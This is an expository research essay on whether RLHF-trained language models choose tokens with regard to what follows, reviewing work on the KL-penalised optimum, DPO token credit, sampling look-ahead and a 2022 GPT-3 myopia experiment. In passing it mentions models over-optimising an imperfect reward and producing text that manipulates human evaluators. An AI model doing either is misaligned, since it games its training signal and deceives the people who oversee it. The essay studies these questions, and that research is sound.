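The conversion also works in reverse, and each table of token scores corresponds to exactly one table of token rewards. Computing rewards from token scores along a given answer takes work proportional to the answer's length, but computing token scores from rewards means considering every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴⁰ possible answers of 200 tokens, so RLHF has to approximate the result by sampling. Blondel and colleagues describe this as distilling an energy-based model into an autoregressive one.

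They also bound the error of such an approximation:

KL(model ‖ optimum) ≤ 2 × T × ε

T is the maximum length of an answer, and ε is the largest error in any next-token score, in any context that could follow the prompt. For answers of up to 200 tokens, an ε of 0.001 guarantees a divergence of at most 0.4. An ε of 0.1 raises that limit to 40, which is almost no guarantee. This is a worst-case bound, so typical errors may cause less divergence. But ε also covers contexts that training never reached, so low error on sampled answers wouldn't establish that ε is small.

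For any positive ε, some transformer achieves it, though the result Blondel and colleagues rely on requires the network's internal width to grow with its vocabulary. They don't show that RLHF finds such a network. They also acknowledge that the next-token score must both reflect the immediate reward and summarise all possible futures, using only the text so far.

Their experiments used synthetic data small enough for exact calculation. Sequences of length 4 drawn from 8 tokens gave 4,096 possibilities, and sequences of length 8 drawn from 4 tokens gave 65,536. The transformers had 3,633 or 76,609 parameters. Autoregressive and energy-based models reached the same minimum loss, and the measured divergences stayed within the bound. The models were all trained to fit a known distribution of sequences, without reinforcement learning, so the experiments test the correspondence but not how close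 RLHF comes to the optimum.

### Probabilities as values of future reward

Rafailov and colleagues used the same mathematics to interpret preference-trained models. They studied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which doesn't use a separate reward model or sample new answers during training. It trains on pairs of answers, one preferred to the other, and adjusts the model so that b × log(π(y)/ref(y)) is higher for the preferred answer. In the ideal case, DPO has the same optimum as RLHF with a KL penalty.

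DPO's inventors derived it as a bandit method with whole answers as actions. *From r to Q* derives it again at the level of tokens. The Q in the title is the standard symbol for the total future reward expected after taking an action, here after writing a token. At the optimum,

b × log(π*(token)/ref(token)) = r + V(after) − V(before)

where r is any reward for the token itself and V is now measured in units of reward, so it equals b times the logarithm used by Blondel and colleagues. In the A/B example, V is 0.64 before the opening, 0.41 after A and 0.95 after B. B's probability has risen from 0.3 to 0.56, and 0.5 × log(0.56/0.3) is 0.31, the amount by which V rises when the model writes B. For A the figure is −0.23. Anyone with access to both models' probabilities could in principle read off how much each token improved the prospects of the answer.

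Rafailov and colleagues prove that any language model's token scores are optimal for some reward, including those of a base model that has had no preference training. Being able to read a model's probabilities as values of future reward is therefore no evidence that the model looks ahead. Evidence has to come from checking whether those values match a reward that someone specified independently.

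They tested per-token credit on Pythia 2.8B, an open language model, trained with DPO on summaries of Reddit posts. In one post, the writer had asked for a salary of $38,000 to $45,000, was offered $38,000 for an entry-level job, and wondered whether to negotiate. The researchers compared a correct summary with one altered to mention a $250,000 offer and a management position. They coloured each token by b × log(π/ref). The false salary and job level had noticeably low values, while the other tokens changed little. In two more examples, the method picked out an invented knee injury in a post about running and an iPhone in a post about cameras.

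The DPO model was trained only on comparisons between whole summaries, so the result suggests that training can turn feedback on whole answers into different credit for different tokens. Rafailov and colleagues call the evidence qualitative, and they report no error rate over a larger set. The examples are also weak evidence about whether the model looks ahead. Given the post, "250k" is already wrong when it appears, so the model could give it a low value without predicting later text. Stronger evidence would be a harmless early phrase that gets a low value because mistakes tend to follow it.

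They also tried beam search. If the log-ratios behave as the theory requires, searching for the most probable text amounts to searching for the answer with the highest reward after the KL penalty. On 256 test prompts, with GPT-4 as the judge, keeping five partial texts instead of one raised by 10–15% the rate at which the model's summaries beat the human-preferred ones. With more than five, the summaries became much longer and won less often, which they interpret as a sign of over-optimising an imperfect reward. They reported results for DPO models at three penalty weights, but not for the same search on the model before DPO. Beam search can also improve text from models without preference training, so the gain is consistent with their explanation but doesn't rule out others.

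### When the score already contains the future

Knox and colleagues offer a competing account of what reward models learn. They argue that people comparing two stretches of behaviour judge how good the decisions were, considering where they lead, whereas the usual assumption is that people prefer the stretch that collected more reward. In one of their illustrations, every step subtracts one point, so two paths of two steps each lose two points. One path follows the best route to the goal, while the other leaves the traveller four points worse off than the best route would. People would presumably prefer the first, even though both paths have collected the same reward so far.

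If preferences work this way, a model fitted to them learns the optimal advantage rather than the reward. The optimal advantage is how much an action lowers the total future reward compared with the best available action. It is zero for the best action and negative for every other. An agent with an accurate advantage function can take the highest-scoring action at each step without planning ahead. The discount factor no longer matters, because the immediate score already includes the later consequences.

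For chat models, Knox and colleagues treat a complete reply as the action. Suppose a user asks an ambiguous question and the model asks what the user means. A judge may prefer that reply, even though it contains no answer, because a better answer will probably follow. The reward model would then score it highly. A language model trained only on the score of its current reply would learn to ask such questions, but the foresight about the conversation would come from the judge's preferences.

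Under this account, the score for a whole reply can still affect how its early tokens are trained. Knox and colleagues describe token-by-token generation as an artificial restriction that makes choosing among so many possible replies manageable, and they take no position on whether developers should handle it with reinforcement learning. When developers do use reinforcement learning, PPO still assigns the score at the final token and credits earlier tokens with it. The code is the same whether the score is treated as reward or advantage. The two accounts of preference also agree when both answers start from the same prompt and nothing follows them, because then the answers can be compared only by the reward each one collected.

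The accounts differ more if advantage applies to single tokens, as it does in the work of Rafailov and colleagues. In the A/B example, the log-ratio gives B its own score of 0.31. A model that maximised only such scores would look myopic, but B's score is positive only because good endings tend to follow it. The preference for B still counts as non-myopic, because the definition depends on why a token's probability changed.

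Treating a learned advantage as a reward can also go wrong. Adding a constant to every step's score doesn't change preferences between stretches of equal length, so the preference data can't determine that constant. In tasks of varying length, the constant can determine whether stopping or continuing earns more reward. Knox and colleagues ran 1,080 trials in small grid worlds with simulated preferences. In 75 of them, treating the learned advantage as a reward led to different performance from acting on it directly. They had predicted the direction of the difference from whether going round in a loop earned positive or negative reward, and were right in 73 of the 75. They didn't run the test on language models. Ordinary RLHF adds the score once per answer, so a constant cancels out. If a developer applied such a score at every token, a constant of 0.1 would add 20 points to a 200-token answer,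 and training would favour long answers regardless of their content.

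## Whether the result differs from ordinary prediction

Even without reinforcement learning, a base model can avoid an opening that leads to a bad ending. Suppose its prompt describes a dialogue with an AI assistant that never says anything offensive. If offensive text usually follows token A, a model that predicts well gives A a low probability, because A is unlikely to appear in a dialogue that fits the description. One participant in the 2022 discussion objected on these grounds that the behaviour researchers look for in RLHF-trained models may just be good prediction.

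### Three routes to the same choice

The objector imagined asking a model to choose at random between two answers. Both begin with a neutral token, A or B, but the answer that begins with A ends offensively. A competent model should favour B in each of these cases:

- It is a base model, and its prompt says that the AI is never offensive.
- It has no such prompt, but a developer has trained it to imitate the prompted model, a technique called prompt distillation.
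- Reinforcement learning has given it a low score for every conversation in which it said something offensive.

In every case the model avoids tokens that would naturally lead to offensive text. The objector concluded that researchers should call the behaviour myopic in all of these cases or in none.

Suppose an unprompted base model gives A and B a probability of 0.5 each, and offensive text follows A 80% of the time and B 10% of the time. Inoffensive texts that open with A then have a total probability of 0.10, and those that open with B have 0.45. An ideal predictor that knows the text is inoffensive gives A a probability of 0.10/0.55, or about 0.18. An ideal imitator gives A the same probability, and so does the optimal model under reinforcement learning with a KL penalty and a prohibitively low score for offensive text. This probability alone therefore doesn't distinguish the three models.

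Murphy, one of the two researchers behind the 2022 experiment, replied that the cases differ in how the model was trained and prompted. The prompted model is consistent with myopia, because the steering comes from earlier text and helps predict the next token. The reinforcement-trained model is probably non-myopic, because its training scored many tokens together and it isn't prompted to be inoffensive. After a few hours' thought, Murphy could not think of a plausible myopic algorithm that such training would produce and that would show the same bias, and invited others to find one. For the imitator, Murphy said the answer depends on whether distillation trains on single tokens or on longer completions.

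The weak part of this reply is its treatment of the imitator. If the prompted model writes the training text, an imitator at the optimum cannot gain by predicting one token worse to predict others better. The same is true in pretraining, and it holds however many tokens the developer scores at once. Unlike reinforcement learning, distillation on fixed text does not credit a token with the effects of what the model writes after it.

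With that correction, Murphy's distinction holds, but only as one between causes. The prompted model gives A a probability of 0.18 because the prompt is evidence about what follows, while the reinforcement-trained model does so because answers that opened with A scored badly. Murphy acknowledged that this is not an ideal test for myopia and would have preferred to inspect the models' internals with better tools than researchers had at the time.

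### RLHF as conditioning

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, state the objection mathematically. They first consider reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, where the optimum puts all the probability on the highest-scoring answer, or on several if they tie. They call this distribution collapse, and point out that neither a perfect reward function nor perfect exploration would prevent it.

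The KL penalty changes the optimum to ref(y) × exp(R(y)/b) / Z, the formula from the previous section. Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior, the exponentiated reward as the evidence, and the optimum as the posterior, which is the prior updated on the evidence.

The model is conditioned on its answer passing an imaginary filter. Suppose a reader always accepts an answer with the top score, and accepts any other with probability exp(−d/b), where d is how far its score falls below the top. In the earlier example with two openings, B started at 0.3 and b was 0.5, so the reader accepts every good ending and 13.5% of bad ones. The total probability of accepted answers is 0.7 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.135) = 0.216 for those that open with A and 0.3 × (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.135) = 0.274 for those that open with B. B therefore opens 56% of the accepted answers,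 which is exactly its probability at the RLHF optimum.

A developer could run such a filter without changing the reference model. Korbak and colleagues count rejection sampling, which discards unacceptable answers and draws new ones, as one way to approximate such a posterior. The reference model would still choose B 30% of the time, but B would open 56% of the answers that reached users. The developer could then train a new model on the accepted answers by ordinary next-token prediction. That model would predict best by giving B a probability of 56%, so the ideal RLHF-trained model is also an ideal next-token predictor for a different body of text, the accepted answers.

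Whether the shift towards B sacrifices accuracy therefore depends on the text used to measure it:

| Probability given to B | Average loss on the reference model's answers | Average loss on the accepted answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.69 |

The RLHF-trained model has a higher loss on the opening token, measured on the reference model's answers, for the sake of later tokens. This fits Murphy and Kinniment's definition of non-myopia. But the same probability is the best forecast when measured on the accepted answers, so the two sides of the dispute can agree on every number in the table.

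Korbak and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning is a poor framework for fine-tuning language models. They note that it produces degenerate text without the divergence term, and that generative distributional control, which minimises a slightly different divergence and is not equivalent to reinforcement learning, gets comparable results. They credit the success of RLHF to moving the model towards a target distribution, not to maximising reward. This is a good argument about why RLHF works, but we can infer little from it about what the trained network computes when it chooses a token.

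### Where the equivalence stops

The Bayesian result describes the optimum, and developers usually stop training well short of it. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved a set distance from the reference model. The paper cites experiments by Gao and colleagues in which the penalty raised the reward-model score at a given distance but did not improve the true reward that the score was meant to approximate. The paper says the formal result is unlikely to hold for early stopping, and that results about the limit of training are in any case only suggestive of what happens in practice.

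Korbak and colleagues note that during RLHF the average score rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the divergence from the reference model, a pattern their account does not yet explain.

Conditioning on a flawed score can make a predictor's output very different from ordinary text. Suppose the reference model gives an unusual answer once in 10,000 tries, and that answer scores 2 points more than all the others. Its probability at the optimum is 0.07% when b = 1, but 69% when b = 0.2. The answer might be a clever solution that people overlook or nonsense that the reward model overrates.

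In another online discussion, one participant imagined a game in which human players always make the same poor move, and argued that a model trained by reinforcement learning would eventually find a better one because training selects moves for their results. Another replied that a base model would also make superhuman moves if its prompt said that the player had won by making the next move. The second participant accepted that RLHF could introduce a new kind of failure, in which a model produces text that manipulates its human evaluators, but did not consider this an especially important problem for RLHF. The arithmetic supports the view that conditioning can produce superhuman moves, at least where the reference model gives the winning move some probability. A model described as a predictor may therefore still produce unusual outputs.

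The formula also gives a separate optimum for each prompt, but training covers only some prompts. As with pretraining, two networks that match the optimum on those prompts may behave differently on a new one.

### Stored habits and run-time forecasts

A network can learn to favour B without forecasting anything when it runs. The policy gradient raises the probability of B in contexts where high-scoring text followed it, and this update can produce a simple association between the context and B. Another network might instead estimate, as it writes, how each answer would turn out and choose on that basis. Both networks' choices are non-myopic because later scores caused the preference.

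If a new prompt reversed the situation, so that good endings followed A, the network that relied on a forecast could switch to A at once, while the network that relied on the association would keep choosing B until further training corrected it.

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) contains a possible example of a stored habit. The study used reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, with rewards based on correct answers instead of human preferences. Training raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, from 10.0% to 19.3% on 120 problems from the AIME, an American school competition. The trained model consistently opened its answers with "Alright, I have this problem...".

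That opening improves accuracy even though it has no mathematical content. When Zhang and colleagues forced the untrained model to begin with "Alright", its accuracy rose to 13.2%, an increase about 35% as large as the gain from training. Training plausibly favoured the word because better working tended to follow it. The trained model opens the same way whatever the problem, so it doesn't seem to need a separate forecast for each one. However, the experiment measured the effect of the word, not how the network came to choose it.

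One commenter in the 2022 discussion proposed a middle position between habit and new foresight. Base models already compute properties of the next token that amount to predictions about later ones. The commenter suggested that, to a first approximation, RLHF finds those predictions and uses them in whatever way raises the reward fastest. If so, an RLHF-trained model doesn't consider anything a base model could not. "Non-myopic" would then be a convenient description of the model, or a simple rule for predicting its behavior in new situations.

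Another experiment by Zhang and colleagues fits this suggestion. They ran both models side by side and sampled each token from the base model, but used the trained model's token wherever the two models' most probable tokens differed. This happened at about 4% of positions, and accuracy reached 18.4%, which recovers 90.5% of the gain. Evidently, the base model already had most of what it needed to write a better answer.

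The change was larger than the 4% figure suggests, because every borrowed token becomes context for the text after it. The average answer grew from 3,248 tokens to 6,217. The choice of tokens also mattered, since using the base model's own top choice at the points of disagreement, with the same opening word, gave only 14.7%. The experiment shows that a few decisions account for most of the improvement, but not whether the base model had already computed that those decisions would lead to better answers.

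### Look-ahead from outside the model

If a procedure outside the model can supply look-ahead, then look-ahead within an answer is weak evidence about the model's aims. The beam-search objection from the 2022 discussion relied on this point. Karan and Du (2025) provide a stronger example in *Reasoning with Sampling*, where they asked whether a better way of sampling from an unchanged model could match the gains from reinforcement learning.

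Developers often make a model's output less random by lowering its temperature. This raises each next-token probability to a power α greater than 1, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Karan and Du instead raise the probability of each complete text to the power α. The two methods can favour opposite tokens, though people often assume they are equivalent.

In the earlier example, "a" has probability 0.6 and is followed by one of ten equally likely tokens, while "b" has probability 0.4 and is always followed by "c". Each text that opens with "a" therefore has probability 0.06. With α = 2, lowering the temperature gives "a" a weight of 0.6² = 0.36 and "b" a weight of 0.4² = 0.16, which favours "a" even more. Sharpening whole texts gives "a" a total weight of 10 × 0.06² = 0.036 and "b" a weight of 0.4² = 0.16, which favours "b".

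| α | Probability of "b" at lower temperature | Probability of "b" with whole texts sharpened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 0.16 | over 0.99 |

Sharpening whole texts is also a special case of the RLHF optimum. Raising ref(y) to the power α is the same as multiplying it by exp((α − 1) × log ref(y)), so the score is the text's own log-probability and the penalty weight b is 1/(α − 1). Early tokens gain or lose probability because of what follows them, even though the score uses no human judgement.

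Computing these probabilities exactly would mean considering every possible text, so Karan and Du approximate them. Their sampler writes a block of 192 tokens, picks a random position in the text so far and rewrites everything from there. It keeps the rewrite with a probability that depends on how the two versions compare under the sharpened distribution. After ten attempts, it moves on to the next block. The sampler can therefore replace an early token because of the text that came after it. On mathematics problems, the method generates nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

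They used α = 4 and compared the results with those from their own GRPO training on mathematics problems. The table gives accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems, and HumanEval, a set of programming tasks.

| Model and test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Whole texts sharpened | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
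| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, MATH500 | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 52.4% | 62.2% | 56.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, HumanEval | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |

The sampler comes close to GRPO on mathematics for the Qwen models and does better on programming, which GRPO's training did not cover. But much of the improvement comes from low temperature alone. Sharpening whole texts adds another 3 to 8 points on MATH500. The sampler's largest lead is on HumanEval with Phi, largely because the GRPO run made that model worse at programming.

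Later work improved the sampler. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) approximates the same target one token at a time, without repeated rewriting. *Power-SMC* (2026) introduced a faster parallel method that matched or beat the original in 13 of 16 combinations of model and test. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo et al., 2026) found that the sharpened distribution differs from the base model mainly at a few positions where the next token is very uncertain.

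Using Karan and Du's method, Zhang and colleagues gained 2 to 4 points over ordinary sampling on MATH500, but models trained with reinforcement learning scored about 10 points higher than the method did. On the harder AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, the method gave no consistent gain, and the reinforcement-trained models led it by 6 to 14 points. The share of AIME answers with no final result rose from 12.2% to 22.4%. Some of the shortfall may come from poor sampling of very long texts, so the sharpened distribution might score higher if it were sampled more accurately.

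These results don't refute the beam-search objection. Look-ahead may only help a model produce text it assigns high probability, so finding it inside an answer is not evidence of a hidden aim. But RLHF directs look-ahead towards a learned score, including any errors in that score, so the harmlessness of beam search doesn't show that look-ahead is harmless after RLHF.

### Why reinforcement learning can still do better

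If the RLHF optimum is a known distribution, developers may not need reinforcement learning to reach it. DPO aims for the same optimum by training directly on human comparisons. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, prove that the two approaches give the same result under ideal conditions, which include perfect optimisation and reward models that can express exactly the same preferences as the language models. Neither passing the comparisons through a reward model nor sampling new answers can add information about what people prefer.

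Using a reward model helped in the experiments in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*. The paper describes Pythia models trained to summarise Reddit posts, with the DPO loss used throughout so that only the data differed. The offline version learned from the original comparisons. The online version sampled 25 summaries per post, ranked them with a reward model trained on those same comparisons, and learned from the best and the worst. A later version of the paper, submitted to ICLR 2026, reports that GPT-4o preferred the 1.4-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written ones 49.7% of the time after offline training and 59.3% after a further round of online training. A second round of offline training instead raised the figure to only 52.2%.

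Swamy and colleagues tested several explanations for the advantage. Both versions used the same kind of penalty for moving away from the reference model, so better regularisation could not account for all of it. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online training barely helped, which is evidence against the idea that extra samples simply make optimisation easier. The advantage also persisted when they trained the reward model on a narrower set of answers.

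Their preferred explanation is that judging an answer is easier to learn than writing one. Reward models that scored a whole summary predicted held-out preferences better than models that computed the score from token probabilities. A reward model much smaller than the language model also picked out good summaries about as well as one of the same size as the language model. On this account, reinforcement learning can search for a way of writing that a simple reward model scores highly, while offline training has to learn the harder token-by-token choices directly from the comparisons.

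If this is right, the advantage of online training should vanish when writing a summary is as easy as judging one. To test this, the researchers cut the summaries to two words, which leaves almost no later text for an early token to affect. Online training raised the win rate only from 21.9% to 23.2%. In another test, they kept normal summaries but scored them with ROUGE-L, which counts words that match a hidden human summary in the same order. A judge would need to know the hidden summary, and anyone who knew it could write it out. Online training gave no benefit in this test, where the score was 0.354 before and 0.352 after.

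We would expect the two-word result if reinforcement learning's advantage came from learning how early tokens affect a long answer. The evidence is limited, though, because shortening the summary also changes the task, and GPT-4o supplied the preferences, the reference summaries and the final verdicts. The advantage also disappeared with the ROUGE-L summaries, which were of normal length, so length alone doesn't explain when reinforcement learning helps.

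## The 2022 experiment with offensive and harmless answers

In late 2022, Evan R. Murphy and Megan Kinniment looked for non-myopic choice in OpenAI's models by asking them to pick between an offensive answer and a polite one. They knew of no earlier public experiment that tested a machine-learning model specifically for myopia. Three of the four tuned models leaned away from the offensive answer, but Murphy and Kinniment later realised that a myopic model could do the same. Most of the models also turned out not to be RLHF models.

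### The prompts and the measurement

In a simplified version of the prompt, the model has to choose one of two answers at random. Answer A swears at the reader, then claims that the moon landing was faked, that the earth is flat and that a US president was behind the attacks of 11 September 2001. Answer B is a greeting and an offer of help. The prompt ends with "Answer:", and the researchers compared the probabilities the model gave to "A" and "B" as the next token, ignoring anything it might write after the letter.

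The experiment used the letters "A" and "B" as test tokens because even a model with no foresight might avoid an answer that opens with a swear word, for instance because the word was rare in its training text. The letters are inoffensive in themselves, so Murphy and Kinniment initially reasoned that a model would prefer one of them only if it anticipated the words that came next.

They measured the preference in log-odds, which we can write as

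s = log P(letter of the harmless answer) − log P(letter of the offensive answer)

A model that follows the instruction to choose at random has an s of 0. An s of 1 means a 73:27 split in favour of the harmless answer.

A model may also favour one letter whatever it stands for, so the researchers presented the options in more than one order. If a model favours "A" by 0.5 in this way, s is −0.5 when the offensive answer is A and +0.5 when it is B. These values cancel in the average if both orders are equally common.

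Log-odds don't show the two letters' combined probability. Probabilities of 0.02 and 0.03 give the same s as 0.4 and 0.6, though in the first case the model will nearly always write something else. Strong preferences in opposite directions on different prompts can also average to zero.

The actual prompts had a more complicated structure, which Murphy and Kinniment describe as functionally equivalent. They used it to meet the rules of the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. They inserted about 32 sets of options into about 25 templates to make 1,088 test prompts, each with one offensive and one harmless answer. They also made 1,122 control prompts, in which both answers were offensive or both were harmless. On the controls, they compared the letter of the first option with the letter of the second.

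### Three of the four tuned models leaned away

The researchers tested four GPT-3 base models and the InstructGPT version of each, which OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023), the paper on the contest's results, lists the sizes as 350 million to 175 billion parameters.

| Base model | Parameters | Base model's average | InstructGPT version | Did it lean away from the offensive answer? |
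|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 350 million | near zero | text-ada-001 | yes |
| babbage | 1.3 billion | near zero | text-babbage-001 | yes |
| curie | 6.7 billion | near zero | text-curie-001 | not clearly |
| davinci | 175 billion | near zero | text-davinci-001 | yes |

The three models that leaned away did so relative to both their base models and their own results on the control prompts. Tuning could have changed how a model handles lettered options in general, but that should have shifted the control results too, and their averages stayed close to zero.

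All four tuned models had slightly negative averages on the controls. Murphy and Kinniment could not explain this bias but considered it small enough to be noise. It could also come from a mild preference for one position, which would not cancel out on the controls because neither option is the offensive one. Such a preference would mostly cancel out on the test prompts, so it is unlikely to have produced the main result.

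The result for text-curie-001 is harder to dismiss. The model's average on the test prompts was only slightly above its average on the controls. If tuning reliably produced the lean, text-curie-001 should have shown it too, since it is larger than text-babbage-001 and OpenAI listed the same training method for both. The difference may come from training details that OpenAI did not publish, or from the small number of option sets.

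### Why the error bars are too narrow

The charts in the 2022 post have error bars based on the standard error, which is the spread of the individual results divided by the square root of their number. This formula assumes that each prompt provides independent information, but the 1,088 test prompts reuse 32 or so option sets, with about 34 prompts for each. If one insult has an unusually strong effect on a model, that effect will appear in many of those 34 prompts, and the formula will treat each appearance as independent evidence.

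How much this matters depends on ρ, the share of the variation in s that comes from differences between option sets. With 34 prompts per set, the standard error should be larger by a factor of

√(1 + 33ρ)

The error bars should be about twice as wide if ρ is 0.1, about four times as wide if it is 0.5, and nearly six times as wide if the option set determines everything. Repeated templates widen them further.

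Murphy and Kinniment acknowledged the problem and advised readers to mentally widen the error bars "somewhat", but the bars could need to be considerably wider than that. It would be better to average the results within each option set and calculate the error from those 32 averages. The averages would also show whether the lean appeared across most of the sets or came from a few extreme ones.

### A myopic explanation

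Murphy and Kinniment entered the task in the contest under the name "non_myopic_steering". By the time they published their post in December, they no longer believed the result supported the name.

The model doesn't need to anticipate the offensive text, because that text is already in the prompt. When the model chooses a letter, it can attend to everything before "Answer:", including the "A" and the abuse right after it. Tuning could have taught the model to give a low probability to any token associated with abusive text in its context. Such a model would avoid "A" without computing anything about what it would write next.

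In the non-myopic explanation, "A" loses probability because the model would probably go on to write out the abuse, and abusive answers score badly. In the myopic explanation, "A" loses probability because of where it appeared in the prompt, even if the model would write nothing after the letter. Both explanations predict a positive s on the test prompts and an s near zero on the controls, so the experiment can't distinguish between them. Murphy and Kinniment thought that only a detailed analysis of the model's internals could show with certainty which rule the model was using.

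The non-myopic explanation can also probably account for only a small preference in this design, because a single letter is a complete answer to the simplified prompt. Suppose a model would write out the chosen option only one time in ten, that abusive text lowers the score by 2 points, and that the KL penalty has a weight of 1. The average of exp(R/b) after "A" is then 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.135 = 0.914 of its value after "B". Under the formula for the RLHF optimum, this shifts the log-odds by only 0.09, or from 50:50 to about 52:48. A larger preference would therefore need another cause, unless the model wrote out the options much more often or abusive text lowered the score by much more.

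Human ratings could teach a model to avoid the answer "A" without any regard for later tokens. Someone who reads the prompt and then "A" may give it a low rating for picking the abusive option, even though the answer contains no abuse. That rating would apply to the letter itself in that context.

The prompts didn't describe an inoffensive assistant, and the base models favored neither answer. The separate objection that a base model would also avoid the offensive answer if given such a description therefore doesn't apply directly to these results.

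### Most of the models had not gone through RLHF

Murphy and Kinniment expected non-myopia because RLHF scores whole answers that the model wrote. They called the tuned models RLHF models throughout their post, but corrected this in a footnote.

The confusion was common at the time. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper describes RLHF with PPO, but the models OpenAI offered to customers under the same name were trained differently. In *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), janus pointed to a side note in an OpenAI blog post, which described the available models as using a "similar but slightly different" method with the same human feedback data. For months, janus had discussed the odd behaviour of one of these models with dozens of people, attributing it to RLHF, and nobody had objected.

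In late November 2022, OpenAI published an index that identified the method as FeedME, short for "Feedback Made Easy". FeedME is supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to predict the next token of chosen examples. The examples were answers written by people and model-written answers that human raters had scored 7 out of 7 for overall quality.

OpenAI's index listed text-babbage-001, text-curie-001 and text-davinci-001 as FeedME models but did not mention text-ada-001. McKenzie and colleagues later counted all four as FeedME models. But they cite the index, so they may have grouped the four as a series, and their table is weak evidence about text-ada-001. That is the only one of the four tuned models that could have gone through RLHF, and there is no good evidence that it did.

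One reader had welcomed the experiment as a possible test of whether reinforcement learning makes models more goal-directed than supervised fine-tuning does. The experiment can't test this with these models, because at least three of the four had only supervised fine-tuning.

### What top-rated answers can teach

FeedME still resembles a sequence-level reward in that raters judge the whole answer. Keeping only the top-rated answers works like the imaginary filter in the Bayesian account of RLHF, with human raters deciding which answers pass.

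In the earlier example with two openings, suppose raters give 7 out of 7 to every good ending and to nothing else. Opening B then starts 66% of the training examples, compared with 30% of all answers. A model that learns to predict these examples will favour B, although no rater scored the opening on its own.

FeedME, however, trains on examples that stay the same whatever probability the new model gives to "A", as in pretraining, and whatever the model would have written next gets no new rating. Murphy and Kinniment's argument for expecting non-myopia depends on the model's own tokens shaping the rest of a scored answer, so it doesn't apply to FeedME.

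FeedME also discards information that RLHF uses. It drops both an abusive answer rated 1 and a decent answer rated 6 from the training data, so the model never learns that one was much worse. In RLHF, a low score directly reduces the probability of the tokens in the answer, whereas FeedME can teach a model to avoid abuse only by training it on examples that contain none.

A FeedME model could still inherit habits that began with reinforcement learning. According to commenters on the 2022 update, Jan Leike, a leader of OpenAI's alignment team, said the top-rated samples came from a mix of previously trained models, with probably very few from base models. If some of those earlier models had gone through RLHF, FeedME would have trained the new models to imitate them. Leike did not specify how OpenAI had trained the earlier models, so the origin of the lean remains unknown.

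Some evidence suggests that the two methods produce different behaviour on a related task. A 2023 post from the AI company Conjecture, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, compared text-davinci-002, a FeedME model, with text-davinci-003, which OpenAI trained with PPO. In one of the prompts asking for a random whole number between 0 and 100, the FeedME model concentrated its probability on 97, and the PPO model did not. The comparison covered only a few prompts, and some readers disputed its broader conclusions because they found the PPO model's poetry far more uniform. Still, both tasks ask for a random choice, so Murphy and Kinniment might not have got the same results from an RLHF model.

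A commenter on the 2022 update argued that OpenAI's models were a poor basis for such comparisons because outsiders could not tell what data the models had been trained on. The commenter recommended training several models by different methods on known data.

### The contest and the missing follow-up

Murphy and Kinniment submitted their task on 27 October 2022, the last day of the contest's second and final round. The organisers received 99 submissions across both rounds and awarded 11 third prizes, but no second or grand prizes. The announcement of the final winners, *Inverse Scaling Prize*, does not list this task, and the organisers do not appear to have published a verdict on it.

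The experiment may not have won because the contest required a fairly steady decline in performance as models grew, and the judges ruled out flat or very bumpy trends. The base models' results were flat, and text-curie-001 broke any trend among the tuned models. The judges were therefore not ruling on whether the models were myopic.

None of the winners used the contest's log-odds metrics, which measure how a change of prompt affects a model's preference between two tokens. McKenzie and colleagues warn that the measured effect can grow with model size just because larger models improve faster on one prompt than on the other. In this experiment, a larger model might lean further from the offensive answer simply because it is better at matching letters to options. The organisers asked entrants who used the signed version of the metric to justify it with control experiments, and Murphy and Kinniment's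 control prompts partly provide that justification.

The contest also had access to models better suited to the question. Anthropic provided base models, versions trained by RLHF, and versions trained to imitate a base model given a prompt describing a helpful and harmless assistant. The tuned versions came in seven matching sizes, from about 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Running the task on all three types would have separated the effects of RLHF and imitation. McKenzie and colleagues present results from these models only for the winning tasks.

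Murphy and Kinniment wrote in their December post that they had started a follow-up, which would examine longer answers instead of only the letter. They do not appear to have published its results, and there seems to be no published replication of the original experiment.

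## How to test whether a token choice depends on what follows

A decisive test would change only the score of the text that follows a token. Both candidate tokens would fit the context equally well, the prompt would contain the same words in the same places, and the later text would be equally predictable after either token. If the model's preference between the tokens still changed with the score, the score would have to be the cause.

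Real prompts are rarely this controlled, so a model may avoid a token for reasons other than how later tokens will be scored. It may avoid the token because it appears next to abuse in the prompt (association), or because the model is predicting what a polite person would write (imitation). The reward model may also give the token itself a low score, whatever comes after it.

### Asking for a letter or for the whole sentence

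Murphy and Kinniment planned their unpublished follow-up to separate association from non-myopic choice. It uses two types of prompt. In one, as in their first experiment, a bare letter is a reasonable answer. In the other, the model should say "A." and an abusive sentence if a coin lands tails, or "B." and an offer of help if it lands heads. This prompt stops just before the result of the toss, so the model has to supply "heads" or "tails" and will then probably repeat the matching option in full.

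The abuse appears in both prompts, so a model that only associates nearby tokens with abuse should avoid it equally in both. If later scores affect the choice, the avoidance should be stronger where the abuse is likely to follow. Murphy and Kinniment planned to count stronger avoidance as non-myopia and equal avoidance as probable myopia.

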